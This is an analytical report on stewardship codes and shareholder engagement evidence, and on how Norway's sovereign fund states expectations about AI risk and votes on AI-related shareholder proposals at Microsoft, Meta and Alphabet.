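Private dialogue is harder to measure than voting. When Japan's council of experts reviewed the code in 2019, the Financial Services Agency (2019) relayed the view that investors and companies were talking more but that the talks could be better. The agency's *Proposed revision to the Stewardship Code for public consultation* (2025) acknowledged "some progress" and again called for a move from form to substance. This modest assessment is worth taking seriously because a regulator has reason to present its own code as a success.

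### How companies behave

*Stewardship Code, Institutional Investors, and Firm Value* (Shiraishi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest study of companies. It covers listed companies in 56 countries from 2005 to 2016, during which 13 of the countries introduced codes. It compares the change in countries that adopted a code with the change over the same years in countries that did not (a method called difference-in-differences). Because a code is supposed to work through institutional investors, the study also tests whether the change was larger at companies where institutions held more of the shares.

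They measured value with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Q averaged 1.9 in their sample. They report that it rises by about 0.15 when institutional ownership rises by 28 percentage points (one standard deviation). But more than half of that increase reflects the ordinary link between institutional ownership and value, which existed without any code. The part that appeared after the codes is about 0.07, or 3% to 4% of the average. A second method, meant to correct for institutions choosing companies that are already valuable, gives about 0.13.

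The gain was clear under codes that tell investors to set guidelines for escalation, as the UK code did from 2010. Under the other codes, including Japan's, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups is only weakly significant, so it could be chance, but it fits the idea that boards listen more to investors who are expected to act if refused.

Shiraishi and colleagues also examined payouts and cash holdings. Institutional investors often complain that companies with few good projects hoard cash. Among companies in industries with relatively poor investment opportunities, 28 percentage points more institutional ownership was associated with paying out about 8 percentage points more of profit after a code was introduced, and with cash holdings lower by half a percent of assets.

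This result shows that companies moved less towards hoarding where institutions owned more of their shares, not that companies in general paid out more. The same estimates imply that a company with a quarter of its shares in institutional hands, roughly the sample's average, paid out about 6 percentage points less of its profit after a code than it would have without one, and held slightly more cash. Payouts rose only where institutions owned more than about 45% of the shares.

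Miyajima and Saito (2019), in *Corporate Governance Reform under Abenomics*, reported less encouraging results for Japan. They associated the stewardship code with more institutional ownership, especially at mid-sized companies, but found that the increase led to neither more risk-taking nor better performance. Those were central aims of the code, which began as growth policy. Both studies can be right, since investors may pay more for a company's shares before its results improve, or even if they never do. An average across 13 codes may also hide a weak effect in Japan.

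None of these studies measures a code's effect on AI or on technology risk. Only Shiraishi and colleagues tested research spending, to see whether pressure from investors made companies short-sighted, and they found no significant effect. This is weak reassurance because, for a 28-point difference in institutional ownership, their estimate is compatible with anything from a cut in research spending of nearly 6% of sales to an increase of nearly 4%. Three quarters of the observations in their sample show research spending of 1.5% of sales or less, so the test could have missed a very large change. Total research spending is also a poor measure of safety work, since an AI developer could double its research budget and spend all of the increase on more capable models.

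### Why cause is hard to establish

Investors choose whether to sign a code, and a manager that already plans to hire a stewardship team and vote more critically has good reason to sign, because it can then advertise those plans. A simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories would credit the code with changes the manager would have made anyway. Tsukioka reduces this problem by looking at how each group's voting changed over time, but an institution may sign when it decides to change, and this method could still credit the code with that decision.

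The codes also arrived alongside other reforms. Japan introduced a corporate governance code in 2015, a year after the stewardship code, and companies with few outside directors responded by appointing more. On March 31, 2023, the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked listed companies to pay more attention to their cost of capital and share price. White & Case's *Summary of Shareholders' Proposals for the June 2023 Shareholders' Meetings* treats this request as the latest step in a process that began in earnest with the stewardship code. The Financial Services Agency's *Update on corporate governance reform in Japan* (2025) credits the request with prompting many companies to try to raise their value.

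The 2023 request cannot have affected the results of Tsukioka or of Shiraishi and colleagues, whose data end in 2016, but it makes the recent rise in contested resolutions almost impossible to attribute to any one cause. The 2015 governance code is a problem for both studies. Tsukioka partly deals with it by comparing types of investor in the same years and controlling for each company's share of outside directors. This approach works if the governance code affected signatories and non-signatories alike, which is plausible but unproven.

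Shiraishi and colleagues study 13 countries that adopted codes at different times, so their result depends less on any single Japanese reform. They also reran the analysis as if each code had been introduced five years earlier and found no effect, which suggests that the result does not just reflect an older trend. It could still reflect other reforms that investors like, if governments tend to introduce these together with stewardship codes. The statistical tests allow for random variation between companies but not for shocks shared by a whole country, even though the codes were introduced country by country. Five of the 13 codes date from 2016, the last year of the data. The result is probably much less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest.

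The studies of vote disclosure are the best at separating a rule's effect from other influences. *Every Vote Counts* has a control group of countries and examines a narrow rule with a direct link to the outcome. Uchida and Yoshikawa can compare investors within one country in the same years. But governments choose when to adopt such rules, often because shareholders are already unhappy, so some doubt remains. The FRC's study is the weakest because it relies on applicants' memories and opinions to separate the code's effect from other influences.

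### The paperwork criticism

Others shared Kingman's view that the UK code produced boilerplate. Arad Reisberg, a company law scholar, asked in the title of a 2015 article whether the code was "on the road to nowhere". Paul Davies of Oxford University has argued that its early versions relied on asset managers to engage with individual companies, although they had little commercial reason to pay for this work. A reporting requirement does not change that incentive unless somebody rewards good reports.

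The 2020 version made reports better but also longer. Kao writes in *Stewardship Trends in 2026* that some investors counted their meetings and votes without explaining whether these had improved anything. Several respondents to the FRC's study complained about the time the reports took. Writing reports leaves staff less time to meet companies, and even a large manager with 22 stewardship staff may own shares in thousands of companies.

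Defenders of the codes reply that clients can use the reports to choose between managers. They argue that a pension fund that cares about oversight will move its money to a manager that does it well, and other managers will improve to keep their clients. Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Asset owners told Tilba and colleagues that they were paying more attention to how they selected and monitored managers, and increasingly wanted proof that managers did more than have a policy. Managers named the expectations of owners and consultants as a main reason for applying. The FRC's head of stewardship told IPE that owners felt the code gave them more confidence to hold managers to account.

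No study discussed here shows pension money leaving managers with poor stewardship reports. Shiraishi and colleagues argue from the premise that managers who neglect stewardship lose clients, but they test the value of companies, not where clients put their funds. Savva, in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, questions whether a "market for stewardship" can enforce the code at all, partly because the code's aims are vague and clients want different things. A pension scheme member about to retire may prefer income now, while a younger one has decades to wait for a company to improve. If clients disagree about what good stewardship is, managers can satisfy most of them with an uncontroversial report.

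Katelouzou (2025) is more hopeful and sees the UK code as having moved from narrow engagement with companies towards outcomes and systemic risks. That is a fair reading of the code's text up to 2020, but studies of companies have not yet shown a matching change in behaviour.

On this evidence, the critics are mostly right about narrative reports, because a manager can fill a case study with meetings that led nowhere and a client has little means of checking it. They are mostly wrong about voting records, since a published vote for a particular director is much harder to misrepresent. Domestic institutions in Japan changed how they voted once their votes were public.

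## Does engagement change companies?

Researchers can study private engagement only when an investor shares its records, which a handful have done. These records suggest that companies quite often publish something, set a target or add a director after investors ask. Companies seldom change their main business unless shareholders expect to profit from the change.

### A small holder's requests to American companies

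*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) uses the files of one large asset manager that pressed 613 US companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. On average, the manager owned 0.1% of a company it approached. The researchers grouped its letters, calls and meetings into 2,152 sequences, each about one issue at one company. They counted a sequence as a success if it ended in a "milestone", the manager's term for an improvement by the company.

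By that measure, 18% of the sequences succeeded. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), a summary of the later version of the paper, reports a rate of 24% for governance requests and 13% for environmental and social requests. Successful sequences took two or three contacts and nearly a year and a half on average. The 18% is probably too low, because the records stop in mid-2009, when many requests were still open. Of the sequences that began before 2007, 28% succeeded, compared with 5% of those that began later.

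In the year after the manager first contacted these companies, their shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 2.3%. The gain was 7.1% where the manager got the changes it wanted, and there was no gain where it failed. This is consistent with the changes benefiting shareholders, but companies that were already doing well may also have found it easier to agree to them.

A milestone shows that a company did what the manager wanted, but not that it did so because the manager asked. In December 2006 the manager wrote to a well-known technology company about its environmental record, then phoned in January and signed a group letter in February. In May the company announced new environmental commitments, and the manager logged a milestone. But Greenpeace had already made demands of the company, and shareholders were about to vote on two environmental proposals at its annual meeting. About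 47% of all sequences began within a week of news coverage of the company, some of it on the same issue, so the manager was often one of several parties asking.

### Larger stakes and requests that pay

In *Returns to Shareholder Activism*, Becht, Franks and colleagues (2008) studied the Hermes UK Focus Fund, which took nearly the opposite approach. The fund, whose manager was owned by BT's pension scheme, bought substantial stakes in poorly performing British companies and pressed them, mostly in private, for changes such as a new chief executive or the sale of a division. The researchers examined whether the fund got the changes it sought and how share prices moved when it did. The fund comfortably beat its benchmarks, and Becht and colleagues attribute most of the excess return to engagement rather than stock picking.

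This kind of engagement is slow when a company resists. Dimson and colleagues cite the fund's median holding period as 469 days for collaborative engagements and 1,284 days for confrontational ones. They also cite studies that found success rates of 41% and 60% for activist hedge funds, compared with 18% in their own sample.

So boards do make large and painful changes for shareholders. But Hermes asked for changes that it expected to raise the share price, so other shareholders stood to gain too, and it chose companies it thought could do better. Its record is therefore a poor guide to requests that mainly benefit people outside the company.

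### Japan's pension fund and its managers

Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) owns about 6% of the Japanese stock market, mostly through index funds. It is not allowed to invest in shares directly, so outside managers vote and talk to companies on its behalf. It pays a few of its index managers extra for engagement, because they otherwise have little reason to do much of it.

*Universal Owner and Impact of Its Engagement Program* (Shibata and Suzuki, 2026) analyses 26,792 engagements by the managers of 21 of the fund's portfolios between April 2017 and December 2022. Shibata and Suzuki had no record of whether the engagements succeeded, so they paired companies that a manager had engaged with and similar companies that none had, matching on size, industry, profitability and other traits. They then compared how each group changed after the first recorded engagement. The comparison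 covered the 1,000 largest companies in Japan's main share index and used separate indicators for each subject of discussion.

At the 10% significance level, 56 of 334 usable estimates showed an improvement and one showed a deterioration. Chance alone would produce about 17 of each. The tests overlap because they cover the same companies together and then again by size, but a split of 56 to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

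Engagement on climate raised the share of companies with an emissions target by 8 percentage points and lowered companies' Scope 2 intensity, which covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat a company buys. It did not significantly lower Scope 1 intensity, which covers emissions from a company's own operations. Shibata and Suzuki suspect this is because a company can switch to a green electricity supplier fairly quickly, whereas cutting its direct emissions may mean changing how it makes things.

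Engagement on board structure added about 0.15 independent directors per company, or one for every seven companies, with no measurable rise in independent directors' share of board seats. It also came with a 6% gain in market value. Conversations about the board seem unlikely to have caused a gain that large by themselves, and managers may have picked companies whose prospects were already improving in ways the matching didn't account for.

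Managers discussed business strategy more than almost any other topic, but clear gains followed only at the 100 largest companies. Because managers had engaged nearly all of those companies, the researchers had to compare them with smaller ones, and they advise caution about the result. They found no significant change in any indicator, including payouts and cash, after talks on financial strategy.

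GPIF supplied the data and had already published much the same results in its *Evaluation Project on the effects of engagement* (2024), so the study is partly an investor's assessment of its own programme. Another weakness is that other investors may have engaged the comparison companies. Becht, Franks and two co-authors had the same problem when they studied one of the managers that GPIF pays to engage, as they explain in *Does Paying Passive Managers to Engage Improve ESG Performance?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). If the comparison companies were under pressure too, the study would understate the effect of engagement in general, though it would still provide little evidence of what GPIF's own managers added.

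### Norway's study of its own climate engagement

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign fund, tried to measure its own influence in a three-part study, *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025).

In the first, NBIM used ten language models to classify and score the notes from 31,971 company meetings between 2015 and 2024. The share of meetings that touched on climate rose from 7% in 2015 to over 30% in 2021, then settled at over 20%. The models' scores for the quality of the discussion also rose from 2018. These results are useful for managing a stewardship team, but they measure what NBIM's staff did and don't show whether companies acted on it.

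The second part used NBIM's own assessments of 867 objectives at about 250 companies, most of them heavy emitters. NBIM counted 58% as full or partial successes. But most of the objectives were to explain its expectations, build a relationship or learn about a company's plans, which NBIM could largely achieve through a productive meeting. When it asked a company to change something, the success rate, full or partial, was 26% for disclosure and 22% for a new policy or target.

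Those two figures look almost the same only because NBIM considered 62% of the disclosure requests and 40% of the policy requests too recent to judge. Among the requests it did judge, about two thirds of those for disclosure succeeded (roughly 20 of 29), compared with little more than a third of those for a policy or target (roughly 22 of 61). These numbers are small, and companies that agree quickly are also the first NBIM can judge.

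Technology companies were the least responsive, with success on 29% of all objectives and no progress on 46%. In the other sectors with enough objectives to compare, 54% to 68% succeeded.

For the third part, NBIM took 59 companies that had no credible target for net zero emissions when it first engaged them, and checked how many had set one by May 2025. Ten (17%) had, compared with four (7%) in a matched group of 59 companies that it had not engaged. A difference of six companies could easily be due to chance.

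A second comparison group contained companies whose emissions had just missed the cutoff for engagement. Depending on the starting date, 2%, 4% or 16% of them adopted a target. The 16% counts from October 2021, when NBIM's first engagement began, and is almost equal to the 17% for the engaged companies. Most of the adopters in the comparison group had set their targets before 2023, and by then NBIM had contacted fewer than half of the 59 companies it would engage. Later starting dates give both groups similar time on average, but exclude a period when many companies were setting targets anyway. The first comparison handles timing better because NBIM gave each matched company the same starting date as the engaged company it was paired with.

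NBIM acknowledges that it cannot separate its own effect from that of regulators, competitors and other investors, and that it lacks enough data to tell whether emissions fell. In its case study, NBIM asked a North American steel producer for a net zero commitment in September 2023. Days before they were due to meet, the company announced one, with interim targets and a detailed transition plan. NBIM had raised the subject for years, so it may have helped, but the company is unlikely to have drawn up such a plan in the two months after NBIM's latest request.

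### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1's 2021 campaign was a harder test because the fund challenged what ExxonMobil sells. According to Fortune (2021), the fund argued that carbon capture was very unlikely to spare any oil major from transforming its business if the world cut emissions quickly. The fund owned only 0.02% of ExxonMobil, while small private investors, who usually side with management, owned about 40%, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021).

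The votes had to come from the index managers. BlackRock held 6.7% of Exxon's shares, and Vanguard and State Street together held 13.9%, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021). The three managers' combined stake was about a thousand times Engine No. 1's. If holders of three quarters of the shares voted, and each backed one side, a candidate would need about 38% of all shares to win. The three managers could supply more than half of that.

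Engine No. 1 won smaller allies before those votes. The big public pension funds of California and New York State backed it, as did the British asset manager Legal & General. Exxon made an agreement with D.E. Shaw, a hedge fund that had also called for a change of strategy, and used it to press Engine No. 1 to give up, according to *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge Fund* (2021). Then the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services recommended three of Engine No. 1's four candidates, and Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser, recommended two.

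Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on Exxon's board. BlackRock voted for three of Engine No. 1's candidates and Vanguard for two, and both cited the candidates' experience in energy, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021). BlackRock also voted to keep Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, on the board, which annoyed environmental groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*. BlackRock wanted better oversight of the strategy under the same management.

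Exxon's finances mattered at least as much as climate. The company had just lost $22 billion in a year, and the campaign compared its returns over the previous decade with those of its peers. Large shareholders had also been unhappy for years. BlackRock and Vanguard backed a proposal on climate-risk disclosure in 2017, and BlackRock opposed some of the company's directors in 2020, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). These shareholders already wanted a change when Engine No. 1 gave them candidates to vote for.

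In January 2022 Exxon announced that it aimed for net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The aim did not cover emissions from customers burning the oil and gas it sells, which make up most of its emissions. In 2023 Exxon bought Denbury, a company with pipelines for carbon dioxide, for about $5 billion, and agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources for about $60 billion. In January 2024 it sued two investor groups to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and the groups withdrew the proposal.

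The new directors may have improved how Exxon spends its money, and without them Exxon might have set its net zero aim later, although several rivals had already set one. But Exxon remained an oil company and grew larger. Oil became very profitable again after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the financial half of the campaign's argument was much weaker within a year of the vote.

### Cheap requests and costly ones

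Much of the evidence is consistent with the view that investors get changes that are measurable and cost companies little, but not expensive ones. NBIM had more success with disclosure than with policies and targets, Japanese companies cut Scope 2 intensity but not Scope 1, and Exxon set a target for its operations while buying more oil fields.

But the American records show that even inexpensive requests can fail. Publishing a report costs a large company very little, yet only about 5% of the 62 sequences on sustainability disclosure and reporting succeeded. None of the 26 on managing and reporting emissions did. Some of these requests were probably too recent to have worked by mid-2009, and few companies published such reports in those years, so a board could refuse without standing out. One company published an interim sustainability report only after 14 months of meetings and letters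 and the prospect of a vote on a shareholder proposal filed by the manager and several other institutions.

Costly requests sometimes succeed as well. Hermes won major changes because they were expected to raise the share price. GPIF also summarises a study by Lin, Kimura and Inoue of 2,832 engagements by four managers in Japan. It found that companies cut their carbon dioxide emissions significantly after environmental engagement. This conflicts with the weak result on direct emissions in the larger Japanese study, though one study measured total emissions and the other measured emissions relative to the size of the business.

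Profit therefore explains the pattern better than cost. A board will accept an expensive change if its shareholders expect to gain, and will put off an inexpensive one if refusing has no consequences for the company. Requests that are expensive for the company and mainly benefit others are the least likely to succeed. No study here tests such requests directly, because investors rarely make them and the records do not classify requests by cost.

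Measurability is a weaker part of the division because it affects what researchers can see as well as what companies do. An investor can record a new target on the day a company announces it, but if engagement made engineers more careful about safety, none of these methods would detect it.

### How far climate is a guide to AI

Climate change is the nearest precedent for AI. In both cases a company can profit from a risk that falls largely on others, and a universal owner has some reason to object. Cheap requests, such as publishing a safety policy or adding a director who understands AI, are roughly like asking a company to switch to a green electricity supplier. Costly ones, such as delaying a profitable model or moving staff and computing power from new products to safety research, are closer to asking it to rebuild a steelworks.

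The climate record probably overstates how well engagement would work on AI. Emissions are measured in tonnes, which an investor can compare with last year's figure or a competitor's, but there is no agreed unit for how safe an AI model is. Climate investors could also cite the goal governments set in the Paris Agreement and use an outside body, the Science Based Targets initiative, to check a company's targets against it. An investor who asks for safer AI has to argue about what the goal should be as well as whether the company is meeting it.

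Investors also have less time with AI developers, which can release several models in the year that a typical success took in the American records. Dimson and colleagues also found that engagement worked better at companies with more cash and lower spending on research and equipment. AI developers spend enormous sums on both research and equipment. Together with NBIM's poor results at technology companies, this suggests a lower success rate than the averages, though NBIM's requests concerned climate and may have met little of the resistance that AI requests would provoke.

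Engine No. 1 could also point to ten years of disappointing returns at Exxon. A challenger at an AI developer whose shares had soared would have to ask other shareholders to risk some of those gains. It might find few willing to join, since GPIF's managers were less likely to approach a company when a controlling shareholder owned more of it. Exxon had no controlling shareholder, so it was possible for Engine No. 1 to win the election.

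## What does Norway's sovereign fund ask of companies about AI, and how does it vote?

NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign fund, has published what it asks of companies about AI, and it discloses its votes before each shareholder meeting. Its requests are broad, and a few concern severe risks. But on five ballots at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta between 2023 and 2026, NBIM backed four of the 14 proposals with AI in their titles, and it opposed no director over AI.

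### A large owner with small stakes

The fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global, invests Norway's oil and gas income abroad. It is worth $2.3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*, and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In June 2025 it owned 1.35% of Microsoft. That stake was worth $50 billion and was the fund's second-largest shareholding, after Nvidia, as Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters.

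Norway's finance ministry has given the fund a mandate to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. The mandate also includes a long-term goal for portfolio companies to be compatible with net zero emissions. NBIM mentions no such goal for AI in its account of the mandate, so it has to justify pressing a company about AI mainly as a way to protect returns.

Since 2021 NBIM has published its votes five days before each meeting, with a short reason whenever it opposes the board. In 2023 it also began to give reasons when it sided with the board against sustainability proposals. Early publication gives other investors time to follow. According to NBIM's report for 2024, Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich (Wegerich works at NBIM) found that votes against a proposal rose by about 3 percentage points on average when NBIM announced its opposition. If that average held at Microsoft,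 investors following NBIM would cast about twice as many votes as NBIM itself, but it may well not hold at a company that so many analysts already watch.

NBIM does not coordinate its votes with other investors, so it influences them mainly through what it publishes. In 2025 it responded to the consultation on Japan's stewardship code, and it says it supported the code as a way to promote dialogue between boards and investors. But Japan's new exemption for investors who agree on a vote is of little use to NBIM, because it makes no such agreements. It presses Japanese companies with its own votes, and in 2025 it voted against board members at 116 companies that it thought held too many shares in other companies for the sake of business ties.

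### What NBIM asks for

In August 2023, NBIM's chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Ihenacho, published the fund's view on responsible AI. It applies to companies that use or develop AI, but Tangen and Ihenacho place a "particular responsibility" on developers and owners of AI systems. The fund's requests fall under three headings.

**Board accountability.** The fund expects boards to weigh the competitive benefits of AI against its risks, including those to people and wider society. Boards should have expertise and resources in proportion to the company's exposure. They should also oversee the company's AI policies and promote a culture in which staff apply them. Those policies should follow international standards such as the OECD's AI principles.

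**Transparency and explainability.** The fund expects a company to be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its AI systems, and how they align with human values and intent. The company should give auditors, regulators or other trusted third parties enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. People should also know when they are dealing with an AI system or with synthetic content.

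**Risk management.** Tangen and Ihenacho ask companies to look for risks to people and society as well as to the business, and to evaluate the limits of their AI systems and what would happen if those systems failed. They also ask for safeguards to protect privacy and prevent discrimination and misinformation, with particular care for vulnerable groups such as children.

Three of the fund's risk management requests are the most relevant to long-run safety. It asks companies to apply "additional controls" before developing or deploying systems that could pose particularly severe risks, to ensure effective human oversight and control, and to have their AI systems and risk processes independently verified and regularly audited. Applying the extra controls before development matters because some dangers, such as the theft of a model, can arise before release.

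NBIM also supports regulating AI. Tangen and Ihenacho argue that comprehensive rules would benefit a diversified, long-term investor, partly because clear rules on liability and safety would make markets more predictable. They note that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body, and ask companies to deal constructively and openly with regulators. This is the reasoning of a universal owner, but it is unusual because NBIM is asking for rules that would bind some of its largest holdings.

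But in the view, NBIM does not ask developers to spend a certain amount on safety, delay a model or limit what they build. Nor does it define a severe risk or specify the extra controls. Suppose a developer's own testers conclude that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The board discusses the danger, the company adds a filter, and an auditor it chose confirms that the filter works as described. The company could release the model that week and plausibly claim to have followed every point, because NBIM does not set a level of danger at which a company should hold a model back.

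NBIM makes much more specific requests on climate than on AI. It wants portfolio companies to reach net zero emissions by 2050, wants large emitters to set targets urgently, and expects transition plans with interim targets. It has formal "expectation documents" on ten sustainability subjects, including climate, human rights and children's rights but not AI, and scores companies' disclosures against its expectations. NBIM calls its AI paper a "view", a label it uses for opinions on topical issues at a particular time.

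### Meetings about AI

AI came up much more often after ChatGPT's release. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) discussed it at 631 company meetings in 2023, about a fifth of that year's total, up from 177 in 2022, according to its report *Responsible investment 2023*. The count includes any discussion of AI, and NBIM's portfolio managers attend many of these meetings, so an unknown share of the discussions must have been about sales and costs rather than risk.

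NBIM also sent its view to the boards of 60 of its largest companies and joined an OECD expert group on AI risk. It chose three priorities for its dialogues: harm to children in digital environments, AI in healthcare, and how boards oversee AI at companies that develop models. The work on children led NBIM and UNICEF to publish guidance in 2025 on how companies should report their effects on children online. In 2024 NBIM complained publicly that company boards lacked competence in AI, which suggests that it was still concerned after a year of meetings.

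The reports for 2024 and 2025 give no count of meetings about AI, and their tables of the topics NBIM discussed with companies have no separate row for it. Meetings on data privacy, a related subject, fell from 50 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Meetings on climate also fell by almost half over those two years, so this was part of a wider decline. Outsiders can no longer tell whether NBIM raises AI with companies more or less often than in 2023, or what it asks them to change.

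Tangen's emphasis has also shifted. In the preface to the 2023 report, he stressed that managing AI's risks was as important as using it. In the preface to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*, he discusses AI as a tool for NBIM's own staff. NBIM now uses a language model from Anthropic to search public information on every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. The software flags possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours, and people review the findings before NBIM acts. NBIM reports that in several cases it sold the shares before other investors reacted. This experience should help NBIM's staff ask AI developers better questions, though it also makes NBIM a customer of one of those developers.

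### Votes on AI proposals

The table covers every proposal with AI in its title on NBIM's published ballots for Microsoft's 2023 to 2025 meetings and Meta's and Alphabet's 2026 meetings. The companies' boards opposed all of these proposals.

| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | NBIM's vote | NBIM's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI-generated misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
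| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI-generated misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
| | Sourcing of data for AI | Against | No significant gaps |
| | AI tools for oil and gas production | Against | Not a material risk |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Use of data for AI | Against | No significant gaps |
| | AI tools for oil and gas production | Against | No significant gaps |
| | Censorship in generative AI | Against | No significant gaps |
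| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | For | Disclosure falls short |
| | Use of outside data for AI | Against | No significant gaps |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Third-party assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short |
| | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | No significant gaps |
| | Use of outside data for AI | Against | No significant gaps |
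| | Emissions goals and AI's energy demand | Against | No significant gaps |
| | Water use and AI | Against | No significant gaps |

NBIM has voted consistently by subject, backing all three proposals on misinformation and opposing all four on the data that companies use to build AI. The misinformation proposal at Alphabet asked for a third-party assessment, which is close to the independent verification that NBIM called for in 2023. None of the 14 proposals was about testing models for severe risks or spending on safety, so NBIM had no chance in these ballots to vote on the requests in its published view that matter most for long-run safety.

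The vote on Alphabet's audit committee is the hardest to reconcile with that view. The proposal would have written oversight of AI into the committee's charter, and the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, a Canadian group, urged other investors to support it as a way to give the committee a formal role (SHARE, 2026). Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) had named board oversight at AI developers as a priority, but it voted against the proposal because Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. That could be right, since a board can oversee AI well without this being written into a charter. But NBIM did not say in its published reason which of Alphabet's arrangements satisfied it.

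NBIM takes the reasons for its votes word for word from its voting guidelines, so they explain little about a particular company. In 2023 it used the same paragraph to explain its support for the misinformation report at Microsoft and for a report on Microsoft's taxes. NBIM also opposed proposals on AI in oil and gas at Microsoft in two successive years. It said the first year that the subject was not a material risk for the sector, and the second year that Microsoft had no significant gaps. A company reading these reasons could not tell whether NBIM had changed its mind about the risk.

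Two other proposals concerned AI without mentioning it in their titles. In December 2025 shareholders asked Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks prevented customers from misusing its AI and cloud products. The request followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to Skjeseth's *Norway* (2025). The proposal won 26% of the vote, according to *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). NBIM opposed it, again finding no significant gaps, but backed a separate proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems.

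Six months later, NBIM supported a proposal asking Alphabet to disclose more about the risks of governments using Google's cloud and AI technology. According to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), NBIM's announcement gave the campaign momentum. NBIM may have found Alphabet's disclosure worse than Microsoft's. If so, by announcing its support early, NBIM told Alphabet that a major shareholder considered its disclosure weak, which is useful pressure even when the proposal fails.

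Amazon planned to leave seven shareholder proposals off its 2026 ballot, on subjects including AI, according to Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. NBIM voted for all of Amazon's directors and its executc pay in both 2025 and 2026. In 2024 it voted against Amazon's board five times, each time over sustainability reporting.

### Directors and share classes

NBIM does oppose leaders of these companies, but over board structure. At Microsoft, it voted against Satya Nadella in 2023, 2024 and 2025 because he is both chair and chief executive. It also opposed the company's executive pay in 2024 and 2025.

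At Meta's 2026 meeting, NBIM withheld its vote from one director, John Elkann, because of his other commitments. It backed Mark Zuckerberg, who is both chair and chief executive. NBIM's guidelines allow it to support a founder in both roles "for a limited period" if the board has taken steps to manage conflicts of interest. Zuckerberg has held both since before Meta listed in 2012, so NBIM is interpreting "a limited period" generously. At Alphabet in 2026, it backed all ten directors, including the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, but opposed the executives' pay and a stock plan.

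Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) is much firmer on voting rights. It believes that votes should be proportional to the money an investor has at stake, and that any exception should expire. In 2026 it supported proposals for one vote per share at both Alphabet and Meta. It also backed a proposal that Meta publish its voting results by class of share, which would make it easier to see how outside shareholders had voted. These proposals matter for AI because a company can ignore NBIM on every other subject as long as its founders hold most of the votes.

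NBIM has used stronger tools on climate. It filed four climate proposals of its own at American companies in 2023 and three in 2024. It withdrew two of the 2024 proposals after the companies promised better disclosure, and the third won about 31% of the vote at the pipeline company Kinder Morgan. In 2025 it voted against directors at 35 companies over sustainability risks, which were environmental at 28 companies and social at seven.

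Even on climate risk, which NBIM has worked on for nearly 20 years, it rarely votes against directors. The Norwegian campaign group Future in Our Hands examined 23 important votes at 12 oil and gas producers in 2025 and found that NBIM had opposed directors in only three cases, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*. An AI developer that turned down a request from NBIM would therefore have little reason to expect a vote against its directors.

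### Fewer proposals backed, and exclusions suspended

NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from about 160 in 2024. The total number of such proposals also fell, from 472 to 316. If NBIM had kept supporting about a third of them, it would have supported roughly 107 in 2025. Fewer proposals therefore account for about three fifths of the decline in the number NBIM supported, and a lower rate of support accounts for the rest.

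NBIM attributes its lower support to weaker proposals, many of which it considered misdirected or immaterial. Microsoft's 2025 ballot partly fits that explanation, because two of its six shareholder proposals were about censorship. But NBIM also opposed proposals on AI data that year and the year before, so its reluctance on that subject did not begin with the decline. Ihenacho wrote in the same report that NBIM does not "micromanage companies' boards or dictate operational decisions". A request to delay a model or move computing power to safety research would probably count as both.

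The fund also cannot currently use its most public sanction, which is to exclude new companies. Until November 2025, Norges Bank, the central bank of which NBIM is part, could exclude a company from the fund for unethical products or conduct, usually on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. The government then appointed a committee to review the ethical framework after a dispute over the fund's investments in Israel. The committee is due to report by October 15, 2026. Until a new framework is in place, temporary rules allow Norges Bank to reverse old exclusions but not make new ones.

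NBIM can still sell shares for financial reasons, and it sold out of or avoided 58 companies in 2025 because of sustainability risks. It normally does this only with relatively small investments, and it does not name the companies. Its holding in Microsoft is worth $50 billion, so Microsoft would have no reason to expect a sale.

### New listings

NBIM screens companies for governance and sustainability risks before they list, so it can object early to a new AI developer's share structure. It has also lobbied on share structures in general. In 2024 it opposed British reforms that made dual-class shares easier to use, and it asked the EU to require that extra voting rights expire.

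The listings of SpaceX, which has an AI division, and Anthropic test that position in practice. NBIM can decline to buy at the initial offering, but once a company joins the fund's benchmark index, NBIM's mandate leads it to invest in most cases. Of the 423 companies it analysed on their way into the index in 2025, it avoided or sold 17. The fund will therefore probably invest in a large AI developer even if the founders keep most of the votes.

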